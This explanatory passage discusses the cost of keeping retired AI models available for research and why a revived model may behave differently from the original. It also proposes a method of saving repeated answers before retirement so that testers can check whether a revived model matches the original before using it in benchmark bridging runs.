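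Anthropic cites the cost of keeping models continuously available to the public as a reason for retiring them, but occasional research access might cost much less. In the forum discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter argued that running an old model once a month would need negligible computing power, though reinstalling its software could be expensive. Another expected even occasional restarts to cost almost as much as continuous service. Neither gave figures. A testing period once or twice a year, shared by many research groups, would at least spread the cost of setting up the model.

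A revived model may not behave as it did before, because its answers depend on system prompts, safety filters and other software as well as its weights. According to 量子位, users noticed in September 2025 that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI described this as a safety measure. Running GPT-4o's weights alone would not reproduce what those users saw.

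Before a model is retired, testers can save repeated answers to a few hundred varied questions, along with all the settings they can record. If the provider later restores access, they can ask the same questions again. If the new answers differ from the saved ones no more than repeated saved answers differ from each other, the revived model is probably close enough to use in a bridging run. If they differ more, testers can't use the revived model's scores in place of those the original would have received.
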